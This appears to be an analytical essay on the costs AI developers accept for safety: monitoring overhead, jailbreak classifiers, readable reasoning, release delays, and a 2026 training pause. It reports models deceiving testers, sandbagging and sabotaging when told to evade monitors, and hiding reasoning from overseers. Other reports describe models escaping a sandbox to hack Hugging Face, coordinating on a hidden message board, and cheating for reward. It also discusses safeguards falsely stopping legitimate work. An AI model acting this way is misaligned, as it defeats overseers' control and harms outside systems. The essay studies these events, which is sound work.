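Monitoring an entire RL run adds less than 20 percent to its compute, because the 20 percent overhead applies only to inference, which produces the model's attempts, and not to the weight updates that follow. If the attempts take 60 percent of the run's compute, monitoring adds 12 percent to the total.

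OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it was monitoring, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI released Astra and began monitoring its customers' use as well. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". OpenAI gave no percentage for that cost.

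OpenAI had widened its monitoring again by November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) that the company said it now monitored most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools and all activity by its most capable research models. The share of compute this covers is unclear, because one long agent task can use as much as thousands of short chats. If inference of all kinds takes 60 percent of OpenAI's compute, and the monitors cover between half and all of that inference, they would add between 6 and 12 percent to the company's total compute at the August rate. The rate may have changed, since OpenAI had said that it varied substantially between workloads, and ordinary office work probably triggers fewer investigations than a test of hacking skills.

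Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, against revenue of $6 billion. Monitoring 30 percent of that inference at a 20 percent overhead would have cost $240 million, and monitoring all of it would have cost $800 million.

The overhead can also be compared with OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that this margin had reached 70 percent by October 2025, so running the models took 30 cents of each dollar of revenue. A 20 percent overhead on all of this use would raise that to 36 cents, and the same overhead on three tenths of it would raise it to just under 32 cents. OpenAI could absorb either increase without losing money on each sale. But it does not expect to make a profit until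 at least 2030, so for now its investors are in effect paying for the monitoring.

### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

Anthropic started with about the same overhead, for a different purpose. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude answers, and block exchanges that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get a model past its refusals across a whole subject. Anthropic writes out the permitted and forbidden topics, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them.

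In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a safeguard for Claude. They built the prototype for robustness and invited 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the guarded model to answer all ten weapons questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but it refused far more ordinary requests than later versions did. The improved version blocked more than 95 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for Claude without the safeguard. It added 23.7 percent to the compute used for inference and raised the share of requests refused on Anthropic's Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260.

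Sharma and colleagues presented the system as practical to deploy despite these costs. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that the same costs had limited its viability. By then they had a replacement that was much cheaper to run, which gave them a reason to stress the old system's drawbacks.

Attackers had learned to have Claude answer in code words, for instance by calling a dangerous chemical a food flavouring, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single larger one that reads the answer together with the question. This "exchange classifier" roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but needed 50 percent more compute.

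Next they put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute, reads all traffic, and passes on roughly a tenth of it. The two together use 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 percent, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Combined with newer models and more efficient software, the change cut compute use by a factor of 5.4.

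In the final step, a probe replaced the smaller classifier. The probe uses almost no compute and passes only 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, so total compute falls a further eightfold, from about 43 percent to about 5.5 percent of what running the larger classifier on all traffic would take.

| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Compute for classifiers (previous generation = 100) | Requests refused in normal use | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack attempts |
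|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

The final system adds about 0.8 percent to the compute used for inference, assuming the previous generation still added 23.7 percent. The actual figure depends on the size of the model it guards, since the same classifier adds proportionally less to a larger model. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

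The same methods may reduce OpenAI's overhead by less, because most of Anthropic's reduction came from probes and staged review, and OpenAI's monitoring already used both when the company put the overhead at 20 percent. OpenAI's investigators also have a harder job, because an AI agent exceeding its permissions may look as if it is doing its assigned work, while a request for help with a nerve agent is fairly easy to recognise.

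### Did Anthropic wait for the cost to fall?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind in May 2025, more than half a year before *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented the version that needs the least compute. It seems to have reduced the refusals before the release or soon afterwards, since the previous generation in the table refused 0.073 percent of ordinary requests, a fifth of the increase that Sharma and colleagues had measured. If the compute overhead was still near 23.7 percent, Anthropic accepted paying almost a quarter more to run its most capable public model.

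That would be a higher rate than OpenAI's, but Anthropic itself gained a lot from the safeguards. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect such models against misuse. The policy is Anthropic's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and Sharma and colleagues did their work to meet those commitments. Without adequate safeguards, Anthropic would have had to hold back Opus 4 or break a public promise. The classifiers therefore let it earn revenue from a new flagship model, and that revenue could easily justify a 25% increase in running costs even for a company that put no value on safety.

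Anthropic's decision to adopt the policy is stronger evidence of a concern for safety, since nobody forced it to write rules that would make its models more expensive to sell. But when it published the policy in 2023, it did not know what the classifiers would cost. Once it was bearing that cost, it had an ordinary commercial reason to reduce it. Its investment in cheaper classifiers doesn't mean that 23.7 percent was above its limit, because even a company with a very high limit would prefer to spend less.

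### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Safeguards also inconvenience users, which the compute figures don't measure. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means one request in 2,000 is refused. Some of those requests are dangerous, so the rate for innocent users is lower. But a chemist may trigger a weapons classifier regularly, while someone asking for a recipe is unlikely ever to do so. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, even though the overall error rate was set at the same level.

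OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, long-running agent tasks, and tasks with no obvious connection to security. When this happens in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops.

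Long tasks are especially likely to be stopped by mistake because a monitor checks so many steps. Suppose that it wrongly stops one step in 2,000, and that its errors are independent. A task of ten steps then has a 0.5 percent chance of a false stop, but a task of 1,000 steps has a 39 percent chance. An error rate that nobody would notice in a chatbot could make a long-running agent useless. Developers increasingly sell agents for long tasks, so monitors have to become much more accurate to keep false stops from interrupting users more often.

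OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch "to create more friction than we ultimately intend", and planned to adjust them afterwards. This was a real concession, given that Leike had doubted customers would tolerate even a 10 percent performance tax. The decision is evidence that OpenAI would accept some temporary loss of usefulness, but it doesn't show how much or for how long, and OpenAI did not publish how often the monitors interrupted legitimate work.

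### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

OpenAI's investigators rely partly on chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Current models produce this text anyway, and reading it is far less demanding than tracing the internal circuits that Gao and colleagues studied. It is also less reliable, because a model can leave things out. Whether the text continues to reveal bad behaviour depends on how developers train their models, and keeping it informative may require them to give something up.

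*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, compares models that think for different lengths of time before answering. A developer can often replace a model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model is just as capable and its behaviour is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute in total. The customer gets no extra ability from the added compute, so its benefit is almost entirely safety.

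Developers can also give up some training for the sake of safety. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that if developers penalise a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning, it can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. A developer that wants the reasoning to stay informative therefore has to avoid training on it, even where doing so might improve the model. OpenAI has at times avoided such training, but how much performance it lost, if any, is unknown.

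No developer appears to have knowingly released a weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable. OpenAI accepted less readable reasoning in Astra. On the day it released the model, OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and called readable reasoning a core goal of its research.

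Astra's release does not establish that OpenAI refused to preserve readability, so it does not set an upper bound on what OpenAI would give up for it. OpenAI also found that, without instructions to evade, Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol, so the company may have judged the release safer overall. It may also have had no readable alternative. The swap in *Monitoring Monitorability* replaces a larger model that thinks briefly with a smaller one, but a company releasing its most capable model, thinking for as long as is useful, may have no smaller model that can match it. Keeping the reasoning as readable as Sol's might have required new training methods or a less capable product.

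The decline affects how much protection OpenAI gets from its monitoring. The same 20 percent overhead provides less protection if the model reveals less in the text that the investigators read. OpenAI could compensate by running investigators that use more compute, which would raise the overhead, or by relying more on probes and on the record of what the model did.

### What monitoring is worth to the company that pays for it

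OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to monitor its models. It expanded its monitoring after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, in July 2026. In September, according to EconoTimes, the monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI also uses the results to improve its models' behaviour, and customers prefer agents that stay within their permissions.

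Based on the 2025 figures, it costs about $240 million every five months to monitor 30 percent of inference. Monitoring pays for itself if it prevents incidents that would have cost OpenAI more than that in lost customers, legal costs and delayed releases. A single serious breach could cost that much for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. In the terms used earlier, P may exceed c, so OpenAI's decision to monitor is compatible with a V of zero.

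The timing also supports this conclusion, though not decisively. Before July, OpenAI could already have monitored every training run with tools, but it monitored only those it considered riskiest. Skipping the rest saved at most about 20 percent of their inference compute, if monitoring them would have used a similar share. After the incident, OpenAI itself clearly had more to gain from wider monitoring, but the apparent danger was also greater, particularly once tests in August suggested that Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems by itself. A developer that cared only about its own losses and one that cared about everyone's would both have expanded the monitoring that month.

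OpenAI's choice has since become less voluntary. EconoTimes reported that California sued the company on 18 November, the day OpenAI described the wider coverage, over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments. The state is asking for a court order that would require safeguards. If it wins, only monitoring beyond what the order requires will be much evidence of the most OpenAI would choose to spend.

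## Delayed, restricted and withheld model releases

A developer that monitors its model pays more to run it but can still sell it, whereas delaying the release also means losing sales. The delay gives the developer time to test the model, repair it, or let other people prepare for it. Developers have often given safety as the reason for a delay, and in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its planned launch.

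### What a delay costs

A new model attracts customers and keeps existing ones from moving to a rival. Being first with a new ability also brings publicity, which helps with hiring and fundraising. But a company that already sells a good model loses only what the new one would have added. Suppose it earns 100 a month from its current models, and the new one would raise this to 130 while adding 10 to the monthly computing bill. Each month of delay then costs the company 20, which is the extra 30 in revenue minus the extra 10 in computing.

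The monthly loss from delaying a model tends to grow, because rivals keep improving and customers have more time to switch. If a delay costs 10 in its first month, 20 in its second and so on, a nine-month delay costs 450, while delaying nine models by a month each costs 90. A developer that regularly accepts short delays therefore hasn't shown that it would accept a long one.

The length of a safety delay is harder to establish, because safety work and product work usually happen at the same time. If a model needs five more months of product work, four months of safety tests won't delay the launch, while seven months of tests will delay it by two months.

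Companies also have a reason to attribute delays to safety, because "we need more time for safety tests" sounds better than "the product isn't good enough yet". Sometimes both explanations are true, as when a model deceives its users, which makes it both dangerous and hard to sell.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and published a much smaller version instead (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million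 parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Other groups caught up during those nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. Hugging Face followed OpenAI's example and held back its large model, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. A student in Munich who had planned to publish a replica decided against it after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published one, partly to show that it could be done.

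By November, others had released language models larger than GPT-2, so withholding it no longer offered much protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

This was a genuine safety delay, because OpenAI had all four sizes in February and could have published them together. It cost the company very little money, since OpenAI planned to give the model away and had no product that depended on it. The main losses were some goodwill among researchers and some early uses of the larger versions. The announcement also brought OpenAI far more attention than an ordinary research release would have. OpenAI's willingness to delay a free research model by nine months is weak evidence of what it would do with a product.

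### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, partly to avoid encouraging a race in which developers would lower their safety standards.

Many people have since described this as a six-month or eight-month delay for safety. A forum comment, *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, suggests instead that OpenAI may simply have needed the time to make the raw model useful. OpenAI's preparations included RLHF, which it needed anyway for a saleable product. By Leike's account, RLHF took about three months at the time. If it took that long for GPT-4, safety accounts for at most four of the seven months between the end of training and the launch, and for less if other product work took up some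 of that time.

Some members of the public also used GPT-4 before its official launch. Microsoft had been using it in a preview of its Bing search engine since early February, and confirmed this on the day OpenAI announced the model.

OpenAI considered waiting longer. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked how the timing and style of the launch would affect the risk of a race. They predicted that either a further six months' delay or a quieter launch would reduce that risk. OpenAI launched without the extra delay. The decision was voluntary, and OpenAI was in a position to wait because ChatGPT, which it had released in November 2022 with an older model, was already hugely popular.

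The decision implies that OpenAI valued the predicted reduction less than launching GPT-4 six months earlier. But the company did not publish the size of the reduction the forecasters expected, and it described its forecasting methods as experimental. If it thought the benefit would be small, it might still have accepted a six-month delay for a more effective measure.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, faced a similar choice with fewer resources. It had about 50 employees and no product when it finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei knew that a release could bring the company "fame and fortune" but worried about the consequences. Anthropic held the model back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

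Amodei discussed the decision again in a podcast interview in early 2026, saying Anthropic had feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to make models safe. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the choice "very commercially expensive", and NDTV reported that Anthropic lost its lead in the market as a result.

Fear of starting a race can explain only the part of the delay before ChatGPT's release, from the summer to the end of November, or about three to five months. That period is shorter if Claude was not ready for customers when its training ended. Once ChatGPT was out, the race Amodei had hoped to avoid had started, so Anthropic must have had other reasons to wait another three months or more. It may have wanted further tests, or the product may not have been ready.

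The cost also looks larger in hindsight. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months, but in the summer of 2022 nobody knew a chatbot could do that. Amodei accepted the loss he expected at the time, which was presumably smaller than the one he described in 2026. It is also unclear whether a little-known company would have come close to ChatGPT's success by launching first.

Even so, Anthropic's decision is better evidence of concern for safety than GPT-2's staged release. The company gave up a chance to establish itself with its only product, an apparently serious commercial sacrifice. It appears not to have publicised the decision at the time, so it got little immediate credit. It later benefited from its reputation for caution, but in 2022 that benefit was uncertain.

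### OpenAI's open-weight model

A company can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download, run and modify it, so there is a stronger case for testing it thoroughly beforehand than for a model that runs only on the company's own computers. OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model, its first in years, in early summer 2025. In June it postponed the release, and Altman wrote that the team had achieved something "unexpected and quite amazing", which sounds more like a reason to improve the product than a safety concern.

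On 11 July, a few days before the new date, Altman postponed the release again. This time he said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. Samaa TV reported a broader explanation from Aidan Clark, the vice president of research who oversaw the project. He called the model's capabilities phenomenal but said the team needed more time to release one it was proud of "along every axis". On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, an open-weight model that reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding benchmarks. Kimi K2 gave OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its model before anyone could compare the two.

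OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks after the July date. It also published experiments in which its researchers had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. At least part of the extra time was therefore probably spent on safety work. Like GPT-2, the model was free to download, so OpenAI lost little direct revenue by waiting.

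### Anthropic's restricted Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find thousands of unpatched security holes across all the main browsers and operating systems. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to about forty companies. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical post in the Tech Trenches newsletter, reports that an unauthorised group got into the model on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems.

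A restriction like this can still be useful even if some unauthorized people get access. Forty companies and one group of intruders can do less damage than everyone willing to pay for the model, and software makers gain time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers have comparable tools. How much the restriction cost Anthropic depends on how many other customers would have bought Mythos and whether the company could have served them. The most capable models usually take a lot of computing to run. If Anthropic did not have enough chips to offer Mythos widely, it would have had to ration access anyway, so it gave up less revenue than it could have earned by serving every willing customer.

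The restriction also benefited Anthropic, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is strong advertising for the company's technology. Less than two months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Tech Trenches does not claim that the warnings were marketing, and many other things affected the valuation, but investors did not regard the restricted release as a serious setback.

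OpenAI also restricts some of its most sensitive capabilities to vetted customers, through a programme called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems and one called Rosalind for life scientists. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI charges three times as much for GPT-6 Rosalind as for its predecessor. Customers with specialised needs may be willing to pay a high price, so a developer that restricts a model to them does not give up all the revenue a general release could have earned.

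### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a report in the *Wall Street Journal* that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

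The delay is less doubtful in this case than in the earlier ones. OpenAI had a launch month in mind, named the faults that made it change its plans, and confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had learned of it. If the company had mainly wanted publicity for its caution, it would probably have announced the cancellation itself.

However, the cancelled model was an upgrade, and OpenAI already had a very strong model on sale. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, after a delay in August, and had followed it with two other GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), GPT-6.1 was expected to be much better at working without human help. Until it produced a replacement, OpenAI therefore gave up an improvement over GPT-6 Astra that customers would have wanted.

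OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its replacement for GPT-6.1, by 17 November, less than seven weeks after the earliest date on which GPT-6.1 could have appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, overtook GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Eight days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. By that measure, OpenAI's public models were behind Anthropic's for about a week at most. OpenAI may also have been able to reuse much of its work on GPT-6.1 in the replacement, in which case the development cost was not wasted.

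OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to cancel the model. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or acts outside its instructions, and another serious incident would have been especially damaging after the Hugging Face break-in in July. A company that cared only about its own interests might have done the same. The decision shows that OpenAI would give up several weeks of a valuable upgrade when the safety fault was also a product fault, but not what it would do with a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people.

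### Delays that developers refused

Developers have also declined to spend time on safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous capabilities, and that some testers had less than a week with o3. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests.

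In its defence, OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. That month, it said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was building automated evaluations that could keep up with more frequent releases, and that experts would continue to examine some questions in depth. Automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter test period does not necessarily mean less testing. But automation helps most with questions the testers already know to ask. People who explore a model for months can find abilities that nobody thought to test for, and a few days is too short for that kind of exploration.

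OpenAI had the model, the testers and the money to test o3 for longer, but chose not to wait. It apparently valued several more weeks of outside testing less than launching several weeks sooner. This gives only a loose upper bound on what it would give up for safety, because it may have expected the extra weeks to reveal little. The decision is also hard to compare with the months spent on GPT-4, because OpenAI may have become less willing to delay, or each month of delay may have become more expensive as competitors caught up.

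Other developers also prioritized launch dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. It called the first version experimental, although anyone could use it. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document where it normally reports its safety tests. The company said the model was not at the frontier and did not need one.

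Google may have completed its tests before the launch and needed the extra weeks to write the report. But outside experts could not check the results until the public was already using the model. To avoid this, Google would have had to delay the launch by about three weeks or finish the report sooner. OpenAI's choice is harder to attribute to time pressure, because it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 after the launch either. It may have wanted to save its staff the work, or thought the document would be of little use.

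These refusals help narrow the range. Developers have accepted delays of several weeks, and perhaps a few months, when they had another product on sale, when the model was free, or when its faults would have put off customers. In 2025 they refused delays of a few weeks when the benefit was better testing or earlier disclosure and no one had identified a specific danger. Evidence of a problem may matter more than the length of the delay. A model that lies to its testers gives a developer a concrete reason to stop, whereas further tests might find nothing and the delay would still cost the company money.

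### Withdrawals under government pressure

In June 2026, the US government made some of these decisions for the companies. An executive order that month set up what it called a voluntary framework, through which the government could get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic was able to restore on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) gives this account and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

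Taking the models down for 19 days probably cost Anthropic more than some of the voluntary delays cost their developers, since customers were already using the models. But the takedown isn't evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety. Anthropic had judged the models fit to sell when it released them, and it took them down because the government ordered it to.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a less clear-cut case. OpenAI initially limited it at the government's request, which it was formally free to decline. However, a government that can use export controls to take a model off the market has a lot of influence even when it only asks. A company that complies avoids a possible order, keeps officials friendly and may get permission for a wider release sooner. These private gains could easily have been worth more than a few weeks of sales.

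The framework also makes later releases harder to interpret. A developer that postpones a launch by a month may be repairing the model or waiting for officials to finish testing it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders often cannot tell which delays the developer chose.

### Models that only the company can use

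A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write code, run experiments, look for security flaws and generate training data for the models it sells. By June 2026, Anthropic's model was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company shipped, according to a report that Tech Trenches cites.

In the earlier example, a new model would have added 20 a month to the company's income after computing costs. Suppose it also saves the company 30 a month by speeding up research and engineering. If the company keeps the model to itself, it loses the 20 a month but keeps the 30. It would lose all 50 only if it stopped using the model. The faster research also helps the company build its next public model sooner, which recovers some of the lost income later. The company can also use for research the computing that customers would have used, which could be worth more than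 the 10 a month it saves in the example.

OpenAI treats internal use as a normal stage between research and release. In November, it wrote in an account of its safeguards that staff first use a model in isolated research systems and then in their everyday work. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before this step, monitors everything it does afterwards, and describes the step as a major change in risk.

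By then, it was already clear that unreleased models could be valuable. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Both companies gained publicity from these results without having to sell the models.

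*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some of the strongest hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

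One option under discussion was for companies to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. According to Mills, they could still use the models to provide products for businesses, science and mathematics. A developer that did this would lose the income from selling direct access but could charge for the results. This would cost much less than giving up the models, though the cost would probably grow if rivals sold direct access to similarly strong models.

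The safety benefit would be smaller, too. Keeping a model inside the company prevents criminals from using it to plan attacks, unless they steal it or gain access to it as the intruders did with Mythos. It does much less to stop the model from causing harm on its own. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. An internal model may even have more opportunity to do damage, because it can work on the company's own code and infrastructure, including the systems meant to control it.

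Models can also go unreleased for reasons other than safety. Developers always have models that are newer and stronger than the ones they sell, because finishing and testing them takes time, and some models are too expensive to run for large numbers of customers. To count a model as withheld for safety, an observer would need to know that the company could have sold it profitably and chose not to. The employees' fears make this plausible for some models, but Mills did not report that either company had decided to withhold a particular model permanently, and several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

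In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company said how long a delay it would accept, but Anthropic said it had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more time for security. Such a delay can cost more than postponing a release by the same length of time, because the company can't use the model itself until training is finished.

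## OpenAI's training pause in 2026 and Anthropic's decision not to pause

Pausing the training of a model costs a developer more than delaying its release, because the developer can't use the unfinished model internally either. In the earlier example, this raises the cost of a one-month delay from 20 to 50. If later models build on this one, they may all be delayed by a month too. If ten models are delayed by a month, and each is worth 50 a month more than the one before, the pause costs 500.

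A pause in training also shortens a developer's lead, the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. If a developer three months ahead stops for a month while its rival carries on, it restarts only two months ahead. Holding back a finished model doesn't have this effect, because the developer can keep building on it. A pause shortens the lead less if the developer uses the time for other research, or if something else would have delayed the next model anyway.

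On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's account in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models first used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in how the company processed data. They then gained wider permissions and moved through its internal systems, taking tens of thousands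 of automated actions over a weekend.

The models also broke into four other services. They had been working together for months by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI took about a week to notice the break-in. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had underestimated the system and had not used them for this test. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

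At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined what happened between 7 and 13 July. Redwood concluded that the agents had been pursuing high scores rather than a longer-term scheme, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. RL can teach models this habit, because a model that cheats successfully earns the same reward as one that does the task properly. A better sandbox would not have kept the next model from learning to cheat, so OpenAI had a reason to stop and change its RL as well as repair the sandbox.

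### What stopped and what continued

Right after the break-in, OpenAI halted all frontier-model runs with code execution or internet access in its research clusters. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for Astra, which was not involved in the attack.

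A second problem emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level.

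| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Right after the break-in | Case by case |
| RL on the latest models intended for release | After the break-in; exact date unpublished | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | Gradually; many workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
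| The largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra | Date unpublished | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Date unpublished | Still on hold on 1 September |

During the pause, OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products also continued, and OpenAI did not announce any pause in pretraining.

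OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, so that this work could restart soonest. It also reassigned many researchers to alignment and monitoring. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that the company had also "shifted a lot of compute" to these areas. Some of that compute went to the monitors, which added about 20 percent to the compute needed for the inference they covered. OpenAI did not publish how much compute or how many researchers it had moved in total.

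OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. That was 27 days after the announcement about its cyber capability. OpenAI said it had delayed the release but had never published an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were due to the delay. Altman expected the pause to affect later models more than those about to launch, and the large RL run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for future versions of Astra.

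### About half a point of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two weeks of progress is about half a point (14 × 2/52).

The index can't reliably detect a half-point difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, the highest score up to then, but Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval ran from about 159 to 166. But half a point is a large part of the gap between the two leading companies. OpenAI's best public model before Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 0.8 points behind Fable 5. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was about 5 points behind, which is more than four months of progress at the usual rate. A two-week pause could therefore affect whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the best model, but it would not have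 let Moonshot catch up.

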